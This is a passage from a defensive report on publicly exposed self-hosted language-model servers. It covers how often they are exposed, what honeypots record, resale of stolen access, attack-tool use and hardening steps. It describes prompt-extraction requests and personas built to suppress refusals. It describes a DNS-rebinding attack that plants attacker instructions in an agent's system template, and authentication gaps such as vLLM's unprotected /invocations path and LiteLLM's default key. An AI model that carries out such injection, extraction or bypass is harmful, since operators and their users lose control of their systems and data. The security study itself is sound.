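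A stranger who uses an open server at random therefore gets a model much less capable than those sold on commercial platforms. It can probably write a convincing scam email, translate it into ten languages and sort the replies. It is much less likely to be useful for finding new software flaws or for long programming jobs. The stranger can install a different model, but the server's memory limits how large a model can run at a useful speed.

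Some servers are exceptions, and a stranger can find them by scanning for good hardware. LeakIX found one server running a Llama 3.3 model that used 42 gigabytes of graphics memory, and others with more than 30 models installed. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. A server signed in to Ollama's cloud service may also pass requests on to models far larger than its own hardware could run. Small models have also improved since SentinelLABS collected its data, mostly in 2025, so the same hardware can now run better ones.

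Besides the 48% of hosts that advertised tool calling, 26% had models that reason before answering, and 22% had models that can read images. SentinelLABS worries about the combination of reasoning and tools, because a model with both can break a complex task into steps and carry them out. A stranger who runs the tools on their own machine can still use the exposed model for planning, although small models tend to lose track in long tasks.

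### Whether exposure is growing

The largest reported increase comes from Shodan searches. Cisco's security team, Talos, used Shodan to find 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the same query returned over 25,000 in April 2026. The article acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this cannot explain a 22-fold increase.

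Censys's count suggests that differences in how the scans searched explain most of the increase. In the same month as Cisco's scan, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts before removing decoys, about nineteen times as many as Cisco's query found. The increase from 21,100 to 25,000 is less than a fifth, and two scanners could easily differ by that much on the same day.

Comparisons within one company's data are more reliable. Censys's total for all AI software rose 63% in nine months, from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. An earlier preview, Censys (2026), gave higher totals for both dates, about 183,000 and 294,000, but nearly the same growth rate. Better scanning alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large, particularly since so much of it comes from one new product, OpenClaw, which first shipped with a control panel on January 5, 2026. Pogorelec reports that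 Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. If the 54,000 panels in Sabin's article are part of the July total, they account for about half of the addresses added since October.

That growth may not extend to model servers. The three counts that come closest to measuring open Ollama servers at one time are 10,600 in September 2025, 12,269 in February 2026 and 7,675 in November 2026. They come from three companies with different methods, so the final drop may not be real, but they don't show the number multiplying. Censys could probably settle this by repeating its September 2025 count with the same rule for removing decoys.

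## What strangers do with open servers

Operators seldom watch open servers closely, so most of what researchers know about strangers' behaviour comes from decoy servers, called honeypots. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use an unadvertised honeypot, although companies such as Censys and Shodan routinely scan them.

### What reaches a decoy

Elzer and colleagues of the Technical University of Denmark ran four decoy servers from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two on rented machines in Frankfurt and two on a university network. All four imitated Ollama without running a language model. At each site, one decoy gave only fixed replies. The other could do simple arithmetic and repeat a word on request, and if a visitor told it to download a model, that model appeared in the visitor's list of models. The team added delays to match real software, so a visitor who requested a model with 8 billion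 parameters waited more than eight minutes.

Over 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or model details. Another 19% were for text or embeddings, and 3,983 (1.4%) were attempts to change the installed models.

Lenhard's company, Vectoral, started 14 decoys in late October 2026. Some imitated Ollama and others vLLM or LiteLLM, a gateway that can pass requests to models from many companies. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Each decoy received about 1,090 requests a day, compared with about 870 in the Danish study. The mix of requests was also similar to that in the Danish study, with 76.5% for model lists, version numbers and the like.

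About 6% of the addresses that reached Vectoral's decoys asked for text, compared with at least 36% in the Danish study. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Danish study counted only requests to endpoints that a real Ollama server has. Vectoral counted every address that reached its decoys, including 1,427 that tried to exploit or misuse other software, such as WordPress, and 1,362 that were looking for files of passwords and keys. Programs of this kind try any machine they can reach, and many of them were probably not looking for language models.

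The totals are also a poor guide to how many people are involved, because a few senders produce much of the traffic. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Danish decoy, 22% of that study's total. Traffic was even more concentrated in GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, which covers 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions in eleven days. Their operators tried more than 73 model endpoints, apparently looking for misconfigured gateways that would give them free access to commercial models.

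GreyNoise considers this the work of a professional. It had already seen both addresses trying to exploit many flaws in other software, which is better evidence than the number of requests. GreyNoise argues that so many requests "represent investment", but 80,469 sessions in eleven days is about five a minute, which a simple script on a cheap machine can manage.

### Testing a model before using it

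About 70% of the prompts sent to the Danish decoys were requests to work out a sum, repeat a word or number, or reverse a string of letters. Most prompts from GreyNoise's two busy addresses were "hi" or a question about how many states the United States has. The most common prompt at Vectoral was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, with different numbers each time. One client told Vectoral's decoys 6,408 times to multiply 17 by 19.

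Strangers probably send these prompts to confirm that a real model is answering and to work out which one. Changing the numbers in the riddle catches a decoy that has memorised the answer. Some senders also ask for the name of the underlying model and tell the server not to repeat the name they used for it, which suggests they expect another kind of deception.

They may have good reason to be suspicious. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 system prompts that told the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models, Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Somebody may have been selling access to small models under the names of better ones, which would make the buyers victims too. But Elzer and colleagues don't trace any such sale, and the prompts could equally be tests of whether a server follows instructions.

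Very few prompts resembled real work. The Danish decoys received 51 requests for computer code and about 2,000 general-knowledge or creative requests, many as simple as asking for the capital of France. Some visitors supplied tools for reading and writing files, which suggests they wanted to use the model as an agent. Only 19 of about 56,000 prompts were plainly harmful, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe. Elzer and colleagues find this number remarkably low, given how often visitors tried to download or use models without trained refusals. Attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions were also rare at Vectoral, where they came from about 33 addresses.

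Strangers may want harmful things from open servers more often than decoys record. If they test a server first and send their real prompts only when it passes, a decoy without a model will mostly record tests. The better Danish decoys could add and repeat, but they had no rule for reversing a random string, which visitors asked them to do 1,536 times. Anyone using that test would have discovered the decoy and left.

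The Danish data contain some evidence that a decoy's realism affects the requests it receives. The two decoys with flexible replies received about 3,650 download requests, twenty times as many as the two with fixed replies. However, a similar number of addresses sent download requests to each kind, so one or two persistent senders may account for the difference. Fixed replies seem to have inflated the total number of requests. The decoys that gave them received more than twice as many requests overall, from slightly fewer addresses, and Elzer and colleagues attribute this to programs that kept retrying or checking back.

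### Unfamiliar names on real servers

Nearly all the attempts to change models on the Danish decoys were download requests. All 3,832 of these requests came from 45 addresses, and more than half named an obviously invented model, with words such as "nonexistent" and "probe" in the name. The senders presumably wanted to see whether the server would accept the command.

A more elaborate test sends the server a request with a web address in place of a model's name. Ollama contacts that address to fetch the model, which shows whoever is monitoring the address that the server accepts requests from strangers and can make outgoing connections. GreyNoise saw this test come from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025. It thinks the IP addresses probably belonged to security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

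Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen similar requests from three IP addresses in March and April 2026. Zenity is more suspicious of the senders, partly because security companies had already flagged some of the addresses as malicious. One of the three was an exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so any of the many people who share that address could have caused it to be flagged. Zenity still calls the activity reconnaissance and not yet exploitation. Most of the web addresses that visitors gave the Danish decoys that summer followed the same pattern, including the word "rogue" in the middle, so somebody was probably still running the same tool or a copy of it.

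Tests like these leave traces when the server is real, and Rapid7 looked for them in its November 2026 scan by reading the servers' model lists. As Cornelißen reports, it found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%. One server can show several of these signs:

| Entry in the model list | Servers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marker names such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some with the server's own address in them | 3,091 | Somebody tested whether the server accepts commands |
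| Models downloaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 | Somebody made the server contact a machine of their choice |
| Models from free tunnels (services that give a private machine a temporary public address) or throwaway registries | 1,721 | The same, from a source that is easy to abandon |
| Models named `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` or `claude-3-opus` | 1,190 | Somebody renamed a small model |
| Encoded file paths, for example to the password file `/etc/shadow` | 55 | Somebody tried to read the file |

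A model's name appears in the list only after the server has downloaded or created that model. If nobody on the operator's side recognises the name, someone else was able to send commands to the server. This is a serious finding about real machines, but it does not establish that the person used the model, read any files or harmed anyone.

Some of the names may come from the operators themselves. An operator may download models from a private machine with no domain name, or call a small model `gpt-4o` because another program requires that name. An innocent explanation is less likely for the markers, which appear on 40% of the servers, although some of those servers may be other researchers' decoys. A single scanning program could have left most of the markers, so a handful of intruders could account for thousands of marked servers.

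The method also misses strangers who only send prompts to a model already on the server, since they add nothing to the list, and it can miss those who delete what they added. Few seem to delete anything, as visitors to the Danish decoys tried to create 121 models and sent only six requests to delete one. Operators don't clean up much either, and some of the markers that Rapid7 found dated from June and were still there in November. The share of open servers that strangers have actually used could therefore be well above or below 54.8%.

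### What the operator can lose

The most certain loss is computing time, but it may be small. Each Danish decoy received about 167 requests a day for text or embeddings. Elzer and colleagues timed short prompts on real software at roughly two and a half to three seconds. At that speed, similar traffic would probably occupy a real server for less than ten minutes a day, not counting time spent loading models. A server that gives useful answers is likely to attract heavier use. In a case from June 2026, described below, one stranger used an open server for about fifteen hours over three days.

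Operators who have signed in to Ollama's cloud service face the worse risk of a bill for cloud models. Rapid7 found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of the open servers, but it sent no prompts, and a listed model doesn't prove that the server is signed in. Strangers do try to use these models, as about 17% of the requests for text or embeddings in the Danish study named one.

Cornelißen describes the bills as a risk but gives no example of an operator who received one. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that stolen credentials for commercial cloud services could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day in the worst case, but those services offer far larger models than most open servers can run.

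Strangers also look for sensitive files. They tried to create a model from a system file such as `/etc/shadow` in about 40 requests to Vectoral's decoys. Visitors to the Danish decoys entered the file paths of cloud credentials and private login keys in place of a model's name. On the 55 servers where Rapid7 found encoded paths, the targets included password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key.

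It is unclear whether any of these attempts succeeded. The method resembles one that exploits Probllama, a flaw Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 does not know which versions the servers were running.

Other visitors asked the model for hidden information. In the Danish study, 138 requests told it to print earlier text or something similar. The requests should rarely reveal other people's conversations, because a program that uses Ollama normally resends the whole conversation with each request, and the model keeps no memory between requests. The requests could reveal a system prompt, which matters if the operator has put a password or customer information in it.

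Systems connected to the open servers may hold more information. Rapid7 found models that turn text into searchable numbers on 28% of the servers, and suspects that many of these models help search internal documents. The documents would normally be in a separate database, so a stranger would need access to that too.

Many intruders search directly for tools connected to a model. By late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic on the security company Pillar's decoys came from a campaign looking for MCP servers, programs that give models access to files, databases and other services. Lenhard's table lists 2,161 addresses that also looked for MCP servers. An exposed MCP server can be far more damaging than an exposed model, but it is a separate program, so closing one does not close the other.

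Strangers could also alter an operator's models. Visitors to the Danish decoys tried 29 times to create a model under the name of an official one, which an operator's staff might not notice. In 27 requests, the visitor added a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. Five attempts created "Drakonchik", a fantasy character instructed to recruit students and researchers for a supposed AI institute.

Some visitors put scripts for mining cryptocurrency into the settings of a new model. These scripts probably would not have run, because Ollama reads the settings as a description of a model, not as a program. Another visitor created a model with an instruction to send user data to `attacker.example.com`. This was probably a test, because example.com is reserved for documentation and nobody can register that address.

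Lenhard considers attempts to replace the model the most novel of the attacks Vectoral saw. An attacker who controls the model's answers can also control the tools it calls, and could use them to take over a developer's computer. The worry is sensible for programming assistants, which often run commands on the developer's own machine. Lenhard describes such a takeover as possible but gives no example of one.

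### Resale

Somebody who finds an open server can also sell access to it. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe an operation that they believe does so. Their employer, Pillar, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. They describe the operation in three stages:

1. A network of automated scanners looks for exposed model servers and MCP servers.
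2. Machines connected to a resale website test what the scanners have found, usually two to eight hours later. They try out placeholder keys, list the available models and assess the quality of the answers.
3. The website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

The first two stages fit what other decoys recorded, and the third is a public website. The connection between the stages is the weak point, because Cohen and Fogel do not follow any particular open server from discovery to sale. The delay of a few hours is consistent with the website's owners using the scan results, but they could also be testing servers for their own use.

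Ordinary open servers also may not be able to supply much of the website's stock. Customers who want models from 30 providers are unlikely to be satisfied with a small Llama model on a gaming computer. Stolen keys, or gateways that their operators have connected to commercial accounts, would be far more useful. Whoever was using the two busy addresses that GreyNoise reported seemed to be looking for such gateways.

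One of those two addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is in the range that Cohen and Fogel tell readers to block because of the resale operation. The dates also overlap. GreyNoise and Pillar may have been watching some of the same people, so their totals should not be added together as if they described separate campaigns. Not all of Pillar's 35,000 sessions belong to the resale operation, because the longer version of Cohen and Fogel's report attributes them to several groups.

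Resale mainly harms the server's operator, who supplies the computing time, and the companies whose paid models the website undercuts. It could also harm others, but what the website's customers do with their access is unknown.

### Attacks on other people

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) gives the clearest account of a stranger using an open server for hacking. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig, where Clark directs threat research, saw somebody use a misconfigured Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. The tool could examine a target, match its software to known flaws, write code to exploit them, and search captured files for passwords. It ran elsewhere and used the open server to decide each step.

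Sysdig could see all this because the tool sent its complete instructions with every request. During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the developer added steps and rewrote old ones. The tool connected again two days later with the added steps included. It also requested three commercial models that no Ollama server could provide, which suggests that the developer had written it for paid services and then pointed it at a free one.

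But every target was on a private network. The developer had set up practice applications with invented names, and later used addresses that match those of a well-known training site for hackers. Clark acknowledges that the tool's purpose is unclear and might be legitimate, although using somebody else's server for it is not. The case shows that an open server can support the development of a hacking tool, but its only victim was the server's operator.

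Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an attempt against a live target. On March 20, 2026, somebody sent one of Zenity's decoys a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that searches for security weaknesses. The conversation then directed the agent at an established French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt before it finished.

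The tool's instructions included a statement that testing the target was fully authorised, but that statement would be there whether or not it was true. Zenity does not report asking the auction site whether it had agreed to a test. A professional tester would have little reason to send a client's details through a stranger's server, so Zenity's suspicion seems reasonable.

Zenity also recorded two less advanced attempts on March 19. In one, someone loaded a set of 150 hacking tools but named no target. In the other, someone gave a programming agent a persona designed to suppress refusals and then sent it little more than greetings.

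There is therefore very little documented harm to third parties. The nearest case is the blocked attempt on the auction site. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack anyone else. Elzer and colleagues, Lenhard and GreyNoise also describe no prompts for spam or phishing, which are among the most obvious uses for a small model without supervision.

SentinelLABS makes the wider claim that open servers help criminals attack the public. This is plausible, but it is mostly inferred from what the servers can do and from the lack of monitoring on them. A successful attack would be hard to trace to an open server. The victim would see emails or intrusion attempts coming from the attacker's own machines, with no sign of which model had helped. The server's operator might notice only that the machine was busy.

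Vectoral, GreyNoise, Pillar and Sysdig all sell some form of protection, which may encourage them to emphasise the danger, and their headlines can be more alarming than their findings. Clark's subtitle refers to attackers, for example, but the article leaves open whether the developer had a legitimate purpose. The Danish team, which has no such product, reports the least evidence of harm to outsiders, but its decoys were poorly suited to finding it.

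Elzer and colleagues suggest that future work use a decoy with a small real model behind it. This would be a better test, because the decoy could pass the strangers' checks and record what they ask for next. The researchers would have to decide how much to help someone who wants to write a scam email.

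## Closing a server and requiring credentials

Strangers can use a model server only if they can reach it over the network and it accepts their requests without a credential. An operator can remove either condition, but removing both is safer because several common mistakes leave a server open even though it looks secure from the operator's own computer.

### Default settings

Most of the popular programs accept connections only from their own machine until the operator changes a setting. None of the model servers in this table requires a credential by default. The last row adds the chat page Open WebUI for comparison.

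| Program | Where it listens by default | Credential an operator can require | What the credential covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1, port 11434 | None | Nothing |
| vLLM | No address set, port 8000 | One or more keys | Paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere` |
| llama.cpp | 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | One or more keys | Everything except health checks, the model list and the start page |
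| SGLang | 127.0.0.1, port 30000 | A key and a separate administrator's key | Ordinary requests; the second key is for administration |
| LM Studio | This machine only, port 1234 | Tokens, from version 0.4.0 | All requests to its programming interface |
| Open WebUI | Whichever port the operator publishes from its container | User accounts | The chat page, but not a model server that has its own open port |

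Ollama still offered no key for its local interface in November 2026, and Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists no login feature in the versions released that month. Some programs that connect to Ollama nevertheless require a key, and Ollama tells their users to enter one, marking it "required but ignored". An operator who sees a key in those programs' settings could reasonably think the server checks it.

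vLLM is the exception on addresses. Mintlify's copy of its settings gives no default address, and a server program without one usually listens on every network the machine is on. vLLM can also open ports besides its main one. It uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to pass data between its processes, and vLLM's *Security* warns that PyTorch may listen on all networks even when vLLM runs on a single machine. Setting vLLM's own address does not close those ports, so its operators also need a firewall that admits traffic only to the main one.

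The other three accept only local connections by default and leave credentials to the operator. The August 2026 llama.cpp manual from Debian, a version of Linux, lists no default key. SGLang's *Server Arguments* lists the local address as the default, and SGLang leaves both of its keys unset. LM Studio, a desktop program, has one switch for serving other devices and another for requiring a token, according to its *Server Settings*. An operator could therefore turn on the first and forget the second.

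Open WebUI has its own accounts, and they seem to work, since almost none of the copies that Hou and colleagues found responded without a credential. But the container described in WashU I2DB's *How To Run Open WebUI locally with Ollama* also includes Ollama. If an operator publishes Ollama's port too, strangers can bypass the login.

### Testing from another network

An operator should begin by finding out what a stranger can reach. A request sent from the server itself always gets through, and one from the same office may do so even if the firewall blocks everybody else. Cornelißen suggests connecting a laptop to a phone's hotspot, with any VPN switched off, and requesting the list of installed models:

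`curl -m 5 http://203.0.113.10:11434/api/tags`

Here 203.0.113.10 stands for the server's public address, and `-m 5` makes the command give up after five seconds. If the reply contains the word `models`, the server is open, even if the list is empty. A timeout suggests that the server is closed but doesn't prove it, because the command tests only one address and one port. The server may still be reachable over IPv6, on another port, or through an existing domain name or tunnel. Organisations should also look for machines that staff rented for a quick test and forgot.

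The right test depends on the program. llama.cpp also answers `/api/tags`, and does so without a key even when the operator has set one, according to Debian's February 2026 copy of its source file *server-http.cpp*. Testing that path would therefore make a protected llama.cpp server look open. Requesting text is more reliable, because llama.cpp should refuse a request without a valid key, returning a 401 error (the standard code for a missing or wrong credential) and the message "Invalid API Key". vLLM needs a test of more than one path, as explained below.

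### Keeping the server local or private

If only programs on the same machine use the model, the operator should leave the server on 127.0.0.1, or put it back there. Then there are no passwords to manage, and scanners can't find the server. The operator has to make the change in the settings of the service that starts Ollama. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* points out that a variable typed into a terminal may not affect a managed service, which explains why many setups stop working after a restart.

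One person can still use a local-only server from elsewhere through an SSH tunnel, which sends other traffic over the same kind of connection used to log in to a remote machine. Serverman gives the command `ssh -L 11434:localhost:11434 user@your-server-ip`, which forwards requests made to port 11434 on a laptop so that they reach Ollama as if they came from the server itself. This needs no change to Ollama's address and no new opening in the firewall. It suits an administrator better than a team, because an ordinary SSH account lets its holder do much more on the server than use a model.

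For a known group of people, a private network is usually the best choice. Programs such as Tailscale and WireGuard connect approved devices over encrypted links, so the model server needs no public port and strangers cannot try passwords on it or exploit its flaws. Tailscale can also limit a device to a single port on the server. Every user has to install the software, which rules it out for a public website or for customers. A private network adds no login to Ollama itself, so a colleague with access to the port can still delete every model.

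A firewall rule that admits only certain IP addresses is simpler but cruder. The hosting provider centron notes that such a rule cannot tell apart two users on the same network and does not encrypt traffic. It works well between two servers with fixed addresses, but badly for people whose home or phone IP address keeps changing.

### Putting a gateway in front

Operators need a gateway when some users cannot join a private network or when users need different rights. A gateway is a program that receives every request, checks it and passes on only what the operator allows. The free web server nginx can do this. centron recommends leaving Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and letting nginx handle encryption, passwords and usage limits, so that strangers never connect to the model server directly.

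A server that requires a login also needs encryption. With basic authentication, the simplest kind of login, the user's program sends the name and password with every request, in a form that anyone who intercepts the request can decode. HTTPS encrypts the name and password, along with the prompts and answers.

Each web request carries a Host header, which names the site it is meant for. When Ollama listens only locally, it rejects requests whose Host header names an outside site and returns a 403 error, as ngrok explains in its guide to Ollama. Serverman's sample nginx settings pass the public name along unchanged, so Ollama would probably refuse requests even from users with the right password. The gateway can prevent this by replacing the header with `localhost:11434`, as in Ollama's own nginx example. Changing Ollama's address to 0.0.0.0 also removes the error, because Ollama then stops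 checking the header, but this change can open the port to everyone.

### One key per user, and fewer rights per key

A shared key is hard to withdraw. When somebody leaves or the key leaks, the operator has to replace it for everyone, which gives the operator a reason to delay. If each user has a separate key, the operator can cancel one without affecting the others.

Separate keys can also show who sent a request, but only if the program records which key was used. llama.cpp accepts a file with one key per line, but its ordinary log shows only the type of request, the path, the sender's address and the result. It also reads its keys only at startup, so cancelling one requires a restart. nginx can read a password file with an entry for each person. Its standard log includes the user's name, and cancelling a password doesn't require a restart.

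A simple login in front of Ollama gives everyone who passes it full access to Ollama, including the ability to install and delete models, which most people who need answers from a model have no reason to do. NewReleases' *github kossakovsky/selfhost-ai v1.6.0* covers a package that puts one shared token in front of Ollama, and warns that anyone with a leaked token can download and delete models. The package's checking tool reports an error if the operator has set a public name but left the token empty.

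For Ollama, the gateway has to separate these rights by path. It can let ordinary users reach `/api/generate`, `/api/chat` and `/api/embed`, and refuse everything else. Listing the allowed paths is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a future version may add a path the operator doesn't know about. Administrators can make changes on the server or over SSH.

Even the allowed paths give users some control over the server. A request for text can make Ollama keep a model in memory indefinitely or unload it immediately, which could inconvenience other users. It can also name a cloud model, so an operator who needs only local models should set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`.

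Other programs have part of this separation built in. SGLang has its administrator's key, and LM Studio lets operators give each token specific permissions. In vLLM, anyone with a valid key can load and unload LoRA adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, because those requests use paths under `/v1`. vLLM leaves that feature off by default and advises operators who turn it on to restrict those paths to administrators.

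### Docker and the firewall

Many operators run Ollama in Docker, which keeps a program and everything it needs in an isolated container. Ollama's sample command includes `-p 11434:11434`, which connects port 11434 on the machine to the same port in the container. By default, Docker also accepts connections to that port from outside the machine.

An operator may then try to block the port with `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool. Cornelißen explains that this doesn't help because Docker routes the traffic around `ufw`'s rules. `ufw` will list the port as blocked, but the phone test will still return a list of models. The operator should instead write `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, so that Docker accepts connections only from the machine itself. In versions of Docker before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still connect despite this setting, so Docker may also need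 an update.

### Proxies and tunnels that check nobody

A gateway protects a server only if it checks credentials, and some popular example configurations just forward requests. Ollama's nginx example has no password or encryption, and its examples for the tunnel services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel have no login. All three rewrite the Host header so that Ollama will accept outside requests, which also removes an obstacle for strangers.

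With this mistake, the numerical address times out in the phone test, but the domain name or tunnel address returns the model list without requiring a password. ngrok's guide includes a rule that requires a token before traffic reaches the operator's machine, and tells users to keep it. The rule is worth keeping even if the operator has told nobody the address, because ngrok reuses the same address each time the tunnel starts, so a leaked address keeps working after a restart.

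ngrok also tells users that setting Ollama to 0.0.0.0 makes it listen "on your local network, not the internet". That holds behind most home routers, but not on a rented server with a public address.

### Keys that cover only some paths

vLLM's key has a large gap, and an operator who tests only the usual path will miss it. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested the key check from vLLM 0.33.0 on November 9, 2026. A request for text at `/v1/chat/completions` without a key got a 401 error. The same request at `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, succeeded. So did a request for usage statistics at `/metrics`.

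Chaudary had no graphics processor available, so the test ran vLLM's real checking code in front of stand-in paths that returned fixed replies. This shows that the check lets the request through, but not that a model would answer it. vLLM's documentation describes it as "particularly concerning" that `/invocations` leads to the same text-generating functions as the protected paths. The test and the documentation together leave little doubt that a stranger could use a full server in this way.

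vLLM checks the key only on paths that start with one of a few protected prefixes. Its list of unprotected paths includes `/pause`, which stops the server from generating text, and `/update_weights`, which can change the model's behaviour. A stranger without the key may therefore still be able to disrupt the service.

vLLM's documentation mostly matches its code, but not everywhere. A September 2026 copy of its security page lists `/inference/v1/generate` both among the paths that need a key and among those that an attacker can use without one. The code that Chaudary reproduces includes `/inference` in the protected list, so the path does need a key in version 0.33.0. The same copy of the page lists three protected prefixes, while another version lists four. Testing a particular version is therefore a more reliable way for an operator to find out what it protects than reading the documentation.

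Operators could follow some official instructions without discovering the gap. Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication* tells them to expect success with the right key, a 401 error without a key and a 403 error with a wrong one. In version 0.33.0, a wrong key should also produce a 401. More importantly, all three checks can pass while `/invocations` remains open. Red Hat does warn that the key provides only basic protection.

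Before version 0.22.0, callers could use even vLLM's protected paths without the configured key, because of a flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). According to Chaudary, adding a slash or question mark to the Host header could change the path used in the check, so that a protected path was not identified as protected.

vLLM advises operators not to rely on the key alone and to put a gateway in front that allows only chosen paths. When Chaudary added one with nginx, `/invocations` and `/metrics` both returned 404, the code for a page that doesn't exist. The gateway does not cover vLLM's optional gRPC interface, which uses a separate port and checks no credentials at all. Operators who turn that on have to block the port from outside.

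### Web pages that reach a local server

A server can pass the phone test and still be exposed to web pages its owner visits. The owner's browser runs on the same machine or network as the server, so a malicious page may be able to send the server requests through it.

Researchers at Oasis Security found this problem in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's free package for running AI agents in isolated environments, as reported in The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0 so that the agent's container could reach it. The attack used a technique called DNS rebinding:

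1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain, which the attacker serves on port 11434.
2. The attacker changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1. The page's next request goes to the victim's own machine, and the browser lets the page read the reply because the domain name is still the same.
3. The request reaches Ollama with the attacker's domain in its Host header. Ollama would normally reject it, but it skips this check when it listens on any address other than the local one.
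4. The page uses `/api/create` to change the template that turns conversations into text for the model. From then on, the template adds the attacker's instructions to every system message.

The instructions remain after the page is closed, and they still apply if the agent supplies its own system prompt. The harm could be serious because an agent may have access to files and accounts. But Oasis demonstrated the full attack only on a Mac with Firefox, and nobody had reported a real case by August 25, 2026. An attacker also has to get a suitable victim to open the page, which is harder than scanning for open ports.

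NemoClaw 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux by keeping Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and putting a gateway that requires a token in front of it. At the time of the report, Windows users got only a warning during installation. The underlying weakness is in Ollama, which added the Host check after a similar discovery in 2024 but applies it only when listening on the local address. A server listening on a private network's address also lacks the check, so a web page opened by anyone on that network might reach it.

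An operator can look for the weakness on the server itself by sending a false Host header:

`curl -H "Host: example.com" http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/tags`

A 403 error means the check is working, and a list of models means it is off. Ollama running in a container will probably return the list even if Docker publishes the port only locally, because Ollama has to listen on more than the container's local address to receive traffic from Docker. If a laptop connects to such a container through an SSH tunnel, the laptop has the same weakness. A gateway that requires a credential prevents the attack in all these cases, as long as the page can't reach the server another way.

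llama.cpp is more permissive towards web pages. According to Debian's manual, it lets pages from any website send requests and read the answers by default, so an attacker would not need DNS rebinding. Some browsers may step in and ask the user first. Setting a key solves the problem, since the page does not know it, and operators can also restrict which sites llama.cpp accepts. The program does this itself when an operator turns on its built-in tools, which can read files and run commands.

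### When the gateway is the weak point

A gateway is one more program exposed to the internet, and it may be worth more to an intruder than the model server behind it. LiteLLM, a gateway that some decoys in the previous section imitated, can hold keys to many commercial platforms and read every prompt that passes through it.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways. LiteLLM can check credentials, but operators had left about 9.6% of the gateways (roughly 295) accepting the default master key `sk-1234` or requiring no authentication.

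If the operator of such a gateway had set up no authentication, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator. Administrators could add their own Python code for checking prompts, and Wiz found a way to use this feature to run commands with full control of the server. Besides running up a bill, a stranger could have used that control to get into the company's cloud account, whereas an open Ollama server gives strangers free use of a model.

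Another flaw affected even operators who had chosen a good key. LiteLLM can connect models to tools through MCP servers, and it was designed to accept login tokens for these connections from services such as GitHub. When a token failed LiteLLM's own check, the code let the request through anyway, in case the token was meant for one of those services. Any text therefore worked as a token, including the letter "a". Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers exploit it against its decoys. An attacker's access depended on which tools the operator had made available to every key.

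LiteLLM has since released fixes for these flaws. Wiz also describes how administrators can steal cloud credentials, but LiteLLM does not consider this a vulnerability and has not changed it. A stranger could still use this method on a server with a default or missing master key.

Wiz sells cloud security, but its findings are worth taking seriously because it counted real gateways and its main findings led to fixes. They support using the simplest gateway that does the job, rather than leaving the model server without one. nginx is enough for a small team that needs passwords and a list of allowed paths. LiteLLM makes more sense for an organisation managing many users and several model providers in one place. That organisation should replace the master key before the gateway goes online, install updates quickly and, if it can, keep the gateway on a private network.

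LiteLLM also doesn't separate users' rights unless the operator configures it to. It can forward requests to all of vLLM's paths and require its own key for them. This blocks people without a key from paths such as `/invocations`, but an operator should check whether ordinary key holders can reach `/pause` and `/update_weights`.

### From an open container to a closed server

Suppose a small firm rents a server at 203.0.113.10 and starts Ollama with the standard command:

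```
docker run -d -v ollama:/root/.ollama -p 11434:11434 --name ollama ollama/ollama
```

From a phone's hotspot, the request for `/api/tags` returns the firm's models. An employee blocks port 11434 with `ufw` and repeats the test, but the same list comes back. The employee then removes the container and starts it again with one change:

```
docker rm -f ollama
docker run -d -v ollama:/root/.ollama -p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434 --name ollama ollama/ollama
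```

Docker stores the models in a separate volume, so they survive, along with anything a stranger added while the server was open. The phone test now fails, but the same request still works on the server. If only the firm's own website uses the model, and the website runs on that server, the employee can stop here.

In this case, the staff also need access from home, and the firm doesn't want to install private-network software on their computers. The employee creates a password for each person and sets up nginx as follows:

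```
server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    server_name ollama.example.com;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/ssl/certs/ollama.pem;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/ssl/private/ollama.key;

    auth_basic "Ollama";
    auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/.htpasswd;

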